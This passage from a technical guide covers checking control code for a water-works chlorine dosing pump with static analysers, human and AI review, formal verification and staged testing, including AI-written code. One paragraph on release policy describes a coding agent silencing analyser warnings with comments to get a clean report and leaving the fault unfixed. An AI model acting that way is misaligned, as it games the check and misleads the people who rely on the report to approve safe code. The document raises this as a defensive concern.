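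An analyser first parses the program, breaking its text into a tree of parts. This line becomes an assignment with `DoseTime` on one side and a multiplication of `Setpoint` by 1000 on the other. The analyser then adds each variable's type from its declaration. Some tools do little more than search this tree for suspicious patterns. A pattern for this fault would have to flag every multiplication of an INT by a large constant, including the harmless ones.

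Data-flow analysis follows values through the program. Here it would show that `Setpoint` comes from the operator's screen and that no statement checks it before the multiplication.

Abstract interpretation calculates with ranges of values instead of single values. *A Control Flow based Static Analysis of GRAFCET using Abstract Interpretation* (2023) applies it to GRAFCET, a graphical language for control sequences. The analyser keeps a lower and an upper bound for every variable at every point in the program and computes how each statement changes them. Where two branches meet, it merges their ranges, so 1 to 100 and 2 to 101 become 1 to 101. It repeats these steps until no range changes.

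Without a check, `Setpoint` can be anything from -32,768 to 32,767, so the product can be anything from -32,768,000 to 32,767,000. That doesn't fit in an INT, and the analyser reports a possible overflow. This version repairs it:

```
IF Setpoint >= 0 AND Setpoint <= 32 THEN
    GoodSetpoint := Setpoint;
    SetpointAlarm := FALSE;
ELSE
    SetpointAlarm := TRUE;
END_IF;
DoseTime := GoodSetpoint * 1000;
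```

`GoodSetpoint` starts at 10. One branch sets it to a value between 0 and 32 and the other leaves it unchanged, so the merged range is 0 to 32. Another scan doesn't widen the range. The product is between 0 and 32,000, so the warning disappears. This holds only if nothing else can write to `GoodSetpoint`, so it should not be a variable that the operator's screen or another computer can change.

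The check has to come before the multiplication, because a later check that `DoseTime` is positive would stop -32,536 but let 464 through. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* allows a program to replace a bad value with either a harmless default or the last correct value. One of its examples uses zero as the default, but zero would stop the dosing, so the last correct value is the better choice here.

The programmer could instead make `DoseTime` a DINT, a 32-bit integer, and convert `Setpoint` to a DINT before multiplying. The result would then fit for every setpoint, but the program would still need a range check because it would accept 32,767 seconds, or about nine hours of dosing.

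### What the analyser has to be told

Abstract interpretation is useful because its ranges include every value a variable can have. If the analyser reports no overflow, there is none, provided its assumptions about the controller and the inputs are right. Such an analysis is sound but not complete, in the terms of *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), because it can also warn about faults that cannot happen. For example, if a program stores one tank level in two variables, their difference is always zero, but an analyser that only tracks ranges doesn't record that they are equal and may warn that doubling the difference could overflow.

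The same code can behave differently on different controllers. *ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) gives the example of a tank alarm that should sound at 80 percent and multiplies a sensor reading by 100 to calculate the percentage. On a controller that calculates in 16 bits, a reading of 898, from a tank about 88 percent full, comes out as 23 percent, and the alarm stays silent. The same program works on a 32-bit controller. The dosing line would still fail there, because its result goes into a 16-bit variable.

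The analyser also needs realistic input ranges. Dantas and colleagues used a model checker to check 123 real PLC programs for 16-bit overflow, without limiting the inputs. It reported faults in 54 programs, all of them false alarms. Typically, the program subtracted a small number from an input, and the tool warned about an input of -32,764, which the sensor hardware cannot produce. When the team limited the inputs to the hardware's range of 0 to 1,023, all 54 warnings disappeared. The tool still could not prove those 54 programs safe, and it gave a proof for only 32 of the 123. Frama-C, an abstract interpreter for C, raised the same kind of false alarm on a small test case until the team supplied the range by hand.

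The dosing setpoint, by contrast, arrives over the network, where an attacker can send any value directly to the PLC and bypass the limits on the operator's screen. The analyser should therefore assume the full range of an INT, and its warning about the setpoint is genuine.

### Well-formed code that does the wrong thing

The analyser accepts a limit of 32 seconds because that is the largest whole number of seconds that fits. If the process engineers have worked out that anything over 20 seconds puts too much chlorine in the water, the repaired program still allows an overdose, and the analyser has nothing to report. It also accepts this line:

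`PumpOn := Chlorine > Target;`

Code for a chlorine dosing pump can have matching types and no possible overflow, yet run the pump when the water has too much chlorine and stop it when there is too little. No general rule can forbid this logic, because it would be correct for a pump that adds a chemical to remove chlorine. Finding the mistake requires a specification of what the particular pump should do. A reviewer can compare the code with that specification, and formal verification can check the code against it for every input.

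### Rules for C and for Structured Text

For firmware, the best-known rule sets are MISRA C, which began in the car industry, and CERT C, from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. MISRA C restricts programmers to a more predictable subset of the language that excludes, for example, recursion and dynamic memory allocation. CERT C focuses on security and includes a rule against signed integer overflow. C leaves the result of such an overflow undefined, so a compiler may remove an overflow check that comes after the calculation.

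The tools differ in how deeply they analyse the code. Semgrep matches patterns. CodeQL turns the code into a database and queries it, for example to trace data from an untrusted source to a risky operation. Frama-C and Astrée use abstract interpretation, and Dantas and colleagues note that manufacturers use Astrée in avionics certification.

CODESYS and Beckhoff sell ST analysers for their own programming systems. PLCopen, an industry association, publishes coding guidelines. One rule is that a program should write each physical output only once per scan, which prevents a later statement from overwriting a fault value.

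*Secure PLC Coding Practices* deals with attacks and operating mistakes. As Fluchs (2021), in *Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices Available Now*, described it, colleagues from around the world developed the list together with members of ISAGCA. Many of the practices need more than an analyser:

| Practice | Example from the water works | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Check values from the operator's screen in the PLC | The range check on `Setpoint` | An analyser can find a missing check, but a person has to judge the limits |
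| Detect paired signals that should never be on together | The hypochlorite tank's filling valve gets "open" and "close" at once | A reviewer, or a proof |
| Compare different measurements | The fall in the tank's level should match what the pump delivered | A person who knows the equipment |
| Define a safe state after a restart | Whether dosing resumes when power returns | A person who knows the process |

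The open-source ST checker plc-st-review shows how limited an automatic check can be. According to its *IEC 62443 mapping (industrial cybersecurity)*, it detects passwords written into the code, fixed network addresses and debugging instructions left in a finished program. Its check for unvalidated inputs covers only inputs used as an array index or a divisor, so it would not flag `Setpoint * 1000`. It also cannot tell which inputs someone could reach from the network. The mapping itself needs checking too, because it lists defence in depth as requirement SD-3, but in the 2018 edition of part 4-1 that is SD-2.

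### How much the tools find

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, collected C and Python code from LLMs and looked for inputs that trigger a fault, using a solver, software that finds values satisfying a formula. Six widely used analysers together flagged only 2 of 90 flaws the solver had proved, and both warnings were about a risky text function, not the overflow. Many of the flaws were in calculations of how much memory to reserve, where a large enough number wraps round to a small one and the program reserves too little.

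Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the winning tool. Their solver also let the number in such a calculation take any value. The same assumption produced 54 false alarms in the PLC programs, so some of the 90 flaws might be unreachable in a finished product. Still, the researchers confirmed six of seven selected findings by running the code. The result shows that a clean report from ordinary analysers is weak evidence that C code has no overflows.

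*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,223 C++ programs from three LLMs with 1,695 human solutions to the same programming puzzles. The static analyser Cppcheck flagged 33 to 46 percent of the AI programs, depending on the model, and 45 percent of the human ones. However, tools that detect memory errors and overflows while a program runs found violations in 9.3 percent of the AI programs that compiled and 2.6 percent of the human ones. Integer overflow was nearly eight times as common in the AI code. Most of Cppcheck's warnings concerned style, which explains why they did not separate the two groups. The models were small, and short puzzles are unlike firmware, but a supplier that uses warning counts to compare AI code with its own could reach the wrong conclusion.

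Static analysers often both miss flaws and raise false alarms. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared human judgements of AI-written code samples with the results of two analysers. CodeQL found about a third of the flawed samples, and about two thirds of its warnings were correct. Semgrep found about half of the flawed samples, and about half of its warnings were correct.

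Coding agents can also search for flaws. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code on 110 known memory leaks, uses of memory after its release, and null-pointer errors in C and C++ projects. They also ran the tools on current open-source projects and estimated how many warnings were false:

| Tool | Known flaws found, of 110 | Warnings on the known-flaw test | False warnings in current projects |
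|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 66 | 163 | 9% |
| Claude Code | 65 | 244 | 74% |
| CodeQL | 15 | 1,131 | 86% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 | 23 | 86% |
| Semgrep | 0 | 2 | 100% |

The agents found about four times as many known flaws as CodeQL, with far fewer warnings. The 9 percent for Codex is less certain than it looks because it is based on only about 22 warnings, and Li and colleagues used Codex itself to sort the warnings into true and false, with people checking a sample of its decisions.

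A firmware supplier can improve its tools by describing its own code to them. When Li's team told the tools which of a project's functions reserve and release memory, CodeQL found 28 of the 50 leaks instead of 3, and Claude Code found 48 instead of 40. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) also found that LLMs did better overall than rule-based analysers, but they often gave the wrong line for a flaw, and one model produced more false alarms than any other tool. It recommends LLMs for early screening and rule-based tools for final checks that need high assurance.

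The evidence for Structured Text is thinner. *Fine-Tune LLMs for PLC Code Security* (2025) describes three small models that researchers at Fudan University fine-tuned to find five kinds of flaw, including hidden sabotage code and missing input checks. The test set had 100 safe programs and 500 flawed ones. CodeLlama caught 226 of the flawed programs, and StarCoder2 caught more than 75 percent. Of Qwen2.5-Coder's warnings, 98.8 percent were correct. But five in six test programs were flawed, so a tool that flagged every program would have been right 83 percent of the time. If 5 in 100 programs were flawed, fewer than half of Qwen2.5-Coder's warnings would be correct at the same error rates.

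The flawed programs also came from LLMs, while the safe ones appear to come from an open-source Siemens collection. The models may therefore have learned partly to recognise LLM-written code, which would not help in choosing between two LLM-written programs.

### Reading the code

A review of the dosing logic should start with the written requirement. Before opening the code, the reviewer notes what the pump should do in normal operation, when the chlorine sensor fails, and after a restart. Otherwise the reviewer can easily mistake the code's comments for the requirement. In AI-written code, the same model wrote the comments and the code, so both may contain the same mistake.

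The reviewer first reads the lines that write to physical outputs, because the program can harm the water only through them. From each of these lines, the reviewer works backwards to the conditions that switch the pump on, the variables in those conditions, and everyone who can change those variables. The reviewer then checks the branches for sensor faults and out-of-range values, where generated Structured Text often contains errors, followed by timers and stored values. Display and logging code can wait until the end, unless it can write to a variable that the control logic uses.

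Reading at this depth is slow. A 2009 study by Kemerer and Paulk of programmers' own review records found that reviews at 200 lines an hour or less were effective, but even these found only a little over half of the defects in code. The figure comes from general-purpose software. ST may well take longer to review because the reader has to keep track of what each variable held in the previous scan. At 200 lines an hour, a 600-line program takes three hours, and the approver can use this estimate to set the limit on the size of each change.

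People also tend to trust code that looks finished. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarises research by Ji and colleagues, who found that developers skip critical review of AI output and rate it as more secure than human code despite evidence to the contrary. The same problem affects the text that accompanies the code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that links a change to the wrong problem report. If the developer approves the link unread, later steps rely on it, and the software may assign a reviewer with the wrong expertise. There is little evidence on how reviewers reach decisions about AI-written changes, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), so a plant cannot assume that telling its engineers to be careful will be enough. Written expectations and a minimum reading time are easier to verify than general care.

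### Reviews by another model

An AI reviewer costs little, can read all the code, and often finds flaws left in by the model that wrote it. When Blain and Noiseux asked models to review their own proven-faulty code for security, the models identified 70 of 89 samples as vulnerable. Because every sample was faulty, the test could not measure the false-alarm rate, and a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 89.

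Even a careful AI review may not help a human reviewer. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers who received LLM-written reviews found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. The reviews had drawn their attention to other parts of the code. It is therefore better for human reviewers to finish a first reading before seeing the model's comments.

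The larger risk is that the reviewing model shares the writing model's misunderstanding, as can happen when one model writes both the code and its tests. A model asked to look for faults has a good chance of finding the overflow in the dosing line, because overflows are a familiar kind of fault. But if the requirement is only "limit the dose", without the 20-second limit, nothing in it would lead a model that wrote 32 to flag that number in review. Using a model from another company helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. In Li's test, Codex and Claude Code, which run on models from different companies, found many of the same flaws, and both had trouble with large, complicated files.

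AI review is therefore useful alongside a static analyser, but it is a poor replacement for a human reviewer. Its findings deserve a response, but a lack of findings should not count towards approval.

### What blocks a release, and who may waive it

The team needs to settle this before the first analysis report arrives, when no deadline depends on the answer. For the water works, a reasonable policy would be:

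| Finding | Effect on release | Who may waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible overflow, division by zero or bad array index from a value that arrives over the network | Blocks | Nobody, because a range check is cheap |
| The same fault from a sensor wired to the PLC | Blocks | The utility's control engineer, if someone has documented the sensor's range |
| Password or key in the code | Blocks | Nobody |
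| Memory error in firmware | Blocks | The supplier's head of product security, with evidence that no input can trigger it |
| Code that differs from the requirement | Blocks | Nobody, but the process engineer may correct the requirement |
| Naming and layout | Does not block | The development team |

The policy's strictness should depend on the attacker the system must withstand. IEC 62443 defines security levels from 1 to 4 for this, which are separate from the safety integrity levels used in functional safety. By default, plc-st-review treats an unvalidated input as advisory. Its documentation suggests raising this to a warning that blocks release at level 2 and to an error at level 3, where a person should also record a decision on every minor finding. At level 4, every finding is an error, and the project also needs a qualified tool. For a dosing pump, a missing range check should block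 release at any level, because an operator's typing error is enough to trigger the fault.

The person who submitted the code should never waive a finding in it. A waiver should name the finding, the exact version of the code, the reason and the person responsible, and it should expire when the surrounding code changes. The utility, not the integrator, should have the authority to waive findings in the dosing logic, because the utility supplies the water.

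Most analysers let a programmer silence a warning with a comment in the code, so an agent can silence warnings even without access to the tool's settings. An agent told to produce a clean report may add such a comment instead of fixing the fault. The release process should list every silenced warning and require a signed waiver for each.

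## Formal verification

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program satisfies a property, which is a precise statement about the program's behaviour. An engineer has to write the property because an analyser cannot infer rules specific to the plant, such as that the chlorine pump in a water works must stop when the water stops flowing. Software can then check the dosing program against that rule for every combination of inputs, including those nobody would think to test. The usual technique for PLC programs is model checking, in which a tool builds a mathematical model of the program and examines every state the model can reach. The tool either proves the property or produces a sequence of inputs that violates it.

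### From program to counterexample

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, developed the main open-source tool, PLCverif, for its own control systems. It began using the tool in 2019 and released it publicly in September 2020. *PLCverif* (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, 2022) describes a workflow that starts from the program's source code.

PLCverif translates programs written in two Siemens languages, SCL and the older Statement List, into a model. The model is a graph whose nodes are positions in the program and whose edges are the statements and conditions that lead from one position to the next. Without such a tool, engineers have to write the model themselves, which takes expert knowledge of model checkers.

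The engineer then states the property. One way is to put a special comment at the end of the code. For the dosing program it would be:

`//#ASSERT Flow_OK OR NOT Pump`

In PLCverif, an engineer can write an assertion requiring that, at a given point in the program, either water is flowing or the pump is off. The engineer can also fill in the blanks in a ready-made sentence, such as "Whenever [no flow] is true at the end of a scan, [pump off] is also true." PLCverif turns the sentence into a formula, so the engineer does not need to know the notation.

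PLCverif next removes code that cannot affect the property, such as lines that only update the operator's screen, and passes the rest to one of four existing model checkers. The checker lets every input take any value at the start of each scan. In the simplest method, it starts from the program's initial values, tries every combination of inputs, and records each set of stored values the scan can end with. It repeats this from each of those sets until it finds no new ones. By then it has covered every scan the program could run.

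If the property fails, the checker returns a counterexample that lists the value of each input, scan by scan, up to the failure. PLCverif can save these values in a file for the engineer to replay on a simulator or a real PLC. The replay helps catch false alarms, because one of the checkers has a faster setting that can report a failure the real program would never produce.

The scan cycle makes PLC programs unusually well suited to formal verification. Inputs stay fixed during a scan, so each scan turns one set of inputs and stored values into one set of outputs and new stored values, and the checker doesn't have to consider an input that changes halfway through. *ESBMC-PLC+* represents the whole controller as an endless loop that picks arbitrary inputs, runs the program and checks the properties.

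### The dosing interlock in 16 cases

Suppose the integrator asks an assistant for the part of the dosing logic that switches the pump, and the assistant writes:

```
Pump := Residual_Low AND NOT Fault;
IF NOT Flow_OK THEN Fault := TRUE; END_IF;
IF Reset THEN Fault := FALSE; END_IF;
```

`Residual_Low` is true when the water contains too little chlorine, `Flow_OK` comes from a flow switch in the pipe, and `Reset` is an operator button. The pump must be off whenever there is no flow. If it runs without flow, it keeps adding hypochlorite to the same standing water, and the first customers to draw that water get a concentrated dose.

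Three Boolean inputs give eight combinations. `Fault` keeps its value from the previous scan, which doubles the number to 16. A person could check them all in a few minutes.

The program breaks the rule in two of the 16 cases. In both, the chlorine is low, the flow has stopped and `Fault` is still false, so the first line switches the pump on. The cases differ only in whether the reset button is pressed. If it isn't, the second line sets `Fault` and the pump stops one scan later, which hardly matters when a scan takes 10 milliseconds. But if the operator holds the button down, or it sticks, the third line clears `Fault` again in every scan, and the pump runs without flow for as long as the button stays down.

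An engineer would naturally fix the one-scan delay by moving the `Pump` line to the end, so that it uses the latest value of `Fault`. After this change, two of the 16 cases still break the rule. The reset button is held in both, and the stored `Fault` is true in one and false in the other. The program sets `Fault` because there is no flow, clears it because of the button, and then starts the pump.

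The repair is to make the pump depend on the flow directly:

`Pump := Residual_Low AND NOT Fault AND Flow_OK;`

With this line, no case breaks the rule, wherever it appears in the program. The guarantee applies to the PLC's copy of the inputs, so if the flow stops just after the PLC has copied them, the pump keeps running for about 20 milliseconds, until the end of the next scan.

### Proofs of the wrong property

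The integrator might instead have written the property that the pump is off if `Fault` is set at the end of a scan. This sounds like the same rule, because the program uses `Fault` to record that the flow has stopped. The table shows in how many of the 16 cases each version of the program breaks each property.

| Version of the program | Pump off when there is no flow | Pump off when `Fault` is set |
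|---|---|---|
| As the assistant wrote it | 2 | 1 |
| `Pump` line moved to the end | 2 | 0 |
| `AND Flow_OK` added, in either order | 0 | 0 |

If the property were about `Fault`, the checker would reject the original program, the integrator would move the line, and the checker would then prove the property. The proof would be correct, but the program could still pump chlorine into standing water, because holding the button clears `Fault`, so the property no longer applies.

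The rule about flow is not enough on its own either. A program consisting only of `Pump := FALSE;` satisfies it but never adds chlorine to the water. The engineer therefore also needs to specify that the pump runs when chlorine is low, water is flowing and there is no fault. The utility may also want the pump to stay off after a loss of flow until an operator presses the button. In the repaired program, a stuck button lets the pump restart by itself when the flow returns. The checker will not detect this unless someone has specified the requirement.

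Specialists also specify properties incorrectly. *ESBMC-PLC+* describes a program that runs motor A, waits for a timer, and then switches A off and motor B on. The tool proved that the two motors never run together. It refuted a second property, that B never runs while A is off, in 118 milliseconds with a two-scan counterexample, which *ESBMC-PLC+* treats as a real safety defect. But the counterexample is the program's intended switch from A to B. Together, the two properties forbid B from running at all, because B must run either with A or without it.

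A proof can also succeed because the model leaves something out. An earlier tool from the same team ignored timers and similar blocks when it modelled a pedestrian-crossing program. The orange light could never come on in that model, so every property about it held vacuously and the tool reported the program as safe. An engineer can guard against this by using the checker to test whether the light, or the pump, can come on in the model.

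### Timers, numbers and large programs

If the dosing program reads the chlorine concentration as a 16-bit number instead of a ready-made `Residual_Low` signal, there are 65,536 possible readings and 524,288 cases to check. If operators can also change the target from their screen, there are more than 34 billion cases. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues name numeric variables as one of the main obstacles to checking CERN's industrial programs.

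Some newer tools avoid listing the values by treating each number as an unknown in a formula and using a solver to check whether any value breaks the property. *ESBMC-PLC+* compares its solver-based tool with an older method in nuXmv, one of the checkers that PLCverif uses. The new tool was 400 to 2,000 times faster on programs with timers, and it finished proofs that nuXmv could not complete in two minutes. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the developers tested their own tool against a rival on four small programs, but avoiding the need to list values is a sound reason for the speedup.

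Timers add a second difficulty because their effects come late. A two-second delay lasts 200 scans if each scan takes 10 milliseconds. PLCverif's default checker examines only a fixed number of scans, so with a limit of 100 it would never reach the end of the delay. A clean result would then show only that the property holds for the first 100 scans, so an approver should ask what the limit was.

*ESBMC-PLC+* uses k-induction to remove the limit on how many scans a proof can cover. The tool checks that the property holds in the first few scans, say three, and then that any three consecutive scans that satisfy the property must be followed by a fourth that does. If both checks succeed, the property holds in every scan. The tool counts time in scans, so the engineer has to divide each delay by the scan time, and the result is inexact on a controller whose scans vary in length.

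Some programs are too large for the checkers to verify. In 2022 PLCverif still could not handle some of CERN's projects, and its developers had found no general way to combine proofs of a program's separate parts. One option they were considering was to replace every function with one that returns arbitrary values. If the property still held, it would also hold for the real program. Otherwise, the tool would restore the functions one at a time until it found a genuine counterexample or the program was complete again.

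Manufacturers' ready-made blocks are a further obstacle because many of them hide their code. In *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with a Siemens block that raises an alarm if a device fails to respond in time. They read its manual, ran it in a simulator, and recorded how its outputs changed. They then wrote their own version, about 100 lines long, and proved that it matched the original in every situation they had simulated. A proof that relies on the copy could be wrong if the original behaves differently in a situation they did not simulate.

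### Generators with a checker in the loop

Researchers have also connected model checkers to the LLMs that write the code. *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji et al., January 2024), a project of the University of California, Irvine, and Siemens, has an LLM draft a design and then write ST from it. A syntax checker and the model checker nuXmv examine the code, and any errors go back to the LLM for another attempt, with a person able to step in. The share of successful attempts rose from 47 to 72 percent, and experts' average rating of the code rose from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. The project used models available at the time, such as GPT-4 and Code Llama.

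Agents4PLC, which appeared later in 2024, divides the work among several LLM agents and uses PLCverif as the checker. Yang and colleagues could not reproduce its results because its developers had not released enough detail. Its 117 test tasks became a common benchmark, though engineers later found that some of the expected answers were wrong. A program passes a task if the checker proves at least 80 percent of its properties. This threshold may be reasonable for comparing models, but a program could pass even if its most important interlock was not proved. On this measure, Tu and colleagues report an average of 72.6 percent for their system and 63.9 percent for the best rival.

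Kim and colleagues rebuilt both systems with GPT-5.5 for their simulated-plant benchmark, PLCWorld. In their version of LLM4PLC, the checker accepted one task in 100. Even that proof covered a model of the plan, which the LLM had also written, and not the final ST code. The Agents4PLC version checked the code itself, with these results:

| Outcome of the check | Tasks | Successful runs in the simulated plant |
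|---|---|---|
| All properties proved | 11 | 37 of 40 |
| A property still refuted when attempts ran out | 14 | 49 of 53 |
| Only vacuous proofs when attempts ran out | 6 | 16 of 26 |
| Checker ran out of time | 69 | 148 of 354 |

For 55 of the 69 tasks that ran out of time, the last check was on the range of a number. The programs with refuted properties still succeeded in 49 of 53 runs and broke no safety rule. Their properties may have been stricter than the task required, or the checker may have used sensor readings that never occur in the simulated plant. The groups contain different tasks, so the table can't show how much a proof improves a program's chances of success.

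All three failed runs in the top row appear to come from one program, which was meant to place a workpiece, already held by a gripper, onto a receiver. According to the task description, input X22 becomes true when the receiver has received the workpiece. The LLM treated X22 as a signal that the receiver was ready, and wrote a program that would open the gripper only when X22 was true. But the workpiece can only reach the receiver once the gripper opens. In each of the three runs, the gripper stayed closed for all 1,600 scans.

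The properties also wrongly made X22 a condition for opening the gripper, so the checker found that the code satisfied them and reported success. The free inputs also hid the problem, because X22 can become true at any time in the checker's model but only after the release in the plant. Free inputs are a cautious assumption for a property that forbids something, because the checker tries more situations than the plant can produce. For a property that requires something to eventually happen, they can let code pass that would fail in the plant.

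The gripper's failure was harmless, but a mistake shared by the code and the property could allow a dangerous action. If a model writes both an interlock and its property as though `Flow_OK` were true when the flow switch reports a fault, the checker will verify an interlock that works backwards.

### Who should write the properties

The properties should come from someone who knows the plant and from documents that existed before the code. The 2025 CERN study is a good model. GSI, a heavy-ion research centre in Darmstadt, needed to verify the system that keeps people out of areas exposed to its particle beams. The program had too many configurations to test them all. GSI's engineers, who knew the installation, wrote the requirements. One team at CERN wrote the program and another checked it with PLCverif. When the checkers found a discrepancy, they told the requirement engineers, who worked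 out with the developers whether the program or the requirement was wrong. According to Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, this gave GSI clearer requirements and a program that matched them.

In the water works, the utility's process engineer should write the rules in plain language, using the hazard analysis, the process description and the sensor list. The sensor list needs to state exactly what makes each signal true and when, because that is where the gripper program went wrong. One useful format for the rules is the cause-and-effect matrix, a table of which inputs must switch which outputs. A verification engineer can then turn the rules into properties and go through a few examples with the process engineer, such as what the pump should do if the flow stops while someone is holding the reset button.

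Where possible, the properties should refer to physical inputs and outputs, because a property that mentions `Fault` depends on the program's own record of what is happening, which may be wrong. The team should also test each property by breaking the program on purpose. If someone deletes `AND Flow_OK` and the proof still succeeds, the property does not protect against dosing without flow.

An LLM can help with this work by turning plain sentences into formulas or suggesting situations that the engineer has overlooked. As with AI-written tests, the model should not see the code, and preferably should not have written it. The process engineer still has to approve each property, because only someone who knows the plant can tell whether X22 means "ready" or "received".

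### Cheaper proofs for firmware

The supplier's firmware is mostly C, which is harder to check automatically than a PLC scan because it uses pointers and reserves memory as it runs. Specialists have traditionally had to write each step of a proof for such software by hand. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

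Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published in October 2026 for 123 open-source libraries from Google's OSS-Fuzz project. Each library has small test programs that pass it arbitrary data and fail if it crashes. For 239 of these programs, Anthropic's model, Claude, proved that no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). People don't need to read them, because the core of Rocq, a program for writing proofs, checks every step.

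If all fifteen people who signed Anthropic's account had worked full-time for a month, the total would have been little more than one person-year, plus the cost of running the model. The comparison with seL4 overstates the new method's advantage, because the seL4 proof establishes that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, while the new proofs establish only that the test programs don't fail in certain ways. A library could return a wrong answer every time and still pass verification. Even so, the reduction in effort is large, and Claude also found and patched bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years.

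The PLC's web server is a good candidate for the same method. It has to survive any message sent over the plant network, and engineers can specify that it must not crash without knowing anything about the plant. The supplier would have to adapt the method, because the published proofs assume a single-threaded program running under Linux on a RISC-V processor. Those assumptions don't hold for firmware that handles network messages and control tasks at the same time.

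Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs suit LLMs particularly well because the proof checker rejects any invented step that doesn't follow, and the LLM has to try again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. His argument holds for the steps of a proof but not for the statement it proves, and the gripper program had a valid proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells formal verification, conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the difficult part is now the specification and the model of the system.

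Model checkers have never needed anyone to write the proof, so making proofs easier to write saves less work on the dosing program than on the web server. For control logic, most of the work was already in stating the requirements, modelling the manufacturer's blocks and working out what each counterexample means. LLMs may reduce the work in all three, and might also find proofs for numeric programs on which model checkers run out of time. The 123 libraries are ordinary software, so they are not evidence that LLMs can do either.

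### What lies outside the proof

A proof of ST source code assumes that the compiler translates the code faithfully. PLCverif checks the source, but the controller runs what the manufacturer's compiler produces. Compilers differ even in which programs they accept. MATIEC, the compiler that *ESBMC-PLC+* relies on, rejected 31 of PLCWorld's 100 reference programs because of how they converted or mixed number types. For PC software, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) recommends proving properties of the compiled program, so that a compiler bug cannot invalidate the result. Anthropic's proofs also cover compiled code. PLC owners can't easily do the same if the manufacturer does not publish what its compiler produces.

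The runtime, the software that runs a program, can also have bugs. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes attacking a formally verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and finding a memory error in the runtime it depended on. In a PLC, the runtime determines whether `Fault` keeps its value through a power cut and whether a second program can interrupt the dosing logic mid-scan. *ESBMC-PLC+* models several such programs as if they ran one after another, so its proofs do not cover every interruption.

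A proof applies only to the exact version of the code that the checker examined. Tu and colleagues' system discards all earlier results whenever the agent edits the program, because even a small change can affect several properties. A utility can apply the same rule by recording a cryptographic hash of the verified file and comparing it with the hash of the file an engineer loads into the controller.

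*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about the technique but warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified". An approver should therefore ask which properties the tool proved, for which version, over how many scans, and under what assumptions about the inputs. In the water works, one assumption is that the flow switch works. If its paddle sticks in the open position, `Flow_OK` stays true after the water stops flowing, and the pump keeps running even though the proof is correct.

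## Testing, commissioning and later changes

A proof about the dosing program does not cover the compiler, the controller, the wiring or the flow switch. Tests can cover all of these because they run the program, but each test shows only what happened in that run. Engineers test in stages, and each stage replaces more of the simulation with real equipment.

| Stage | What runs the program | Where the inputs come from |
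|---|---|---|
| Unit test | A PC | A fixed script |
| Simulation | A PC | A model of the plant that responds to the outputs |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | A PLC of the plant's make and model | The same model, through real wiring |
| Factory acceptance test | The PLC that will go to the plant | Test switches or a simulator, with the customer watching |
| Site acceptance test | The installed PLC | The plant |
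| Trial without outputs | The installed PLC | The plant, while the old program still controls it |

### Unit tests

A unit test runs one block of the program by itself, one scan at a time, and records every output, as Chen and colleagues did for CycleBench. With a simulated clock, a test can cover a day of operation in seconds, but it cannot show how long a scan takes on the real controller.

The assistant's first version of the dosing logic shows why the tester should compare outputs at every scan. In both tests below, the chlorine is low throughout and the flow stops at scan 2.

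| Pump | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 | Scan 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | On | Off | Off | Off |
| Actual, reset button released | On | On | Off | Off |
| Actual, reset button held down | On | On | On | On |

A tester who checked only scan 4 would pass the program in the first test. The second test exposes the dangerous fault at any scan from 2 onwards, but someone has to think of holding the button down.

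A test that compares every scan exactly can also reject a good program. When the flow has returned and the operator presses reset, the repaired program starts the pump either in that scan or in the next, depending on where the `Pump` line is in the code. The difference doesn't affect the plant, so the requirement should allow a few scans' tolerance for starting the pump and none for stopping it.

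Most of the other useful test cases are at boundaries. If the longest permitted dose is 20 seconds, the tester should try 19, 20 and 21, then a negative number, and then 33 and 66, which overflowed in the earlier version. For a timer, the tester should check one scan before it expires, the scan in which it expires and one scan after. The tester should also try changing two inputs in the same scan, and check the first scan after power returns.

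### Who writes the tests

An assistant that writes tests after writing the code tends to treat the code's behaviour as correct. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that, on general programming tasks, tests a model generated after faulty code had a fault-detection rate of only 14 percent, significantly below that of tests generated independently. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of the field, warns that tests based mainly on the code may reproduce a defect instead of exposing it.

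These results support the rule that a different person or model should write the tests, using only the requirement. CycleGen also makes each test cite the part of the requirement it checks. Software can confirm that the citation is there but not that it justifies the expected output. A human reviewer can judge that quickly.

Generated tests also need screening. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that only about 40 to 50 percent of generated tests for general software were usable, largely because many were invalid code or semantically incorrect.

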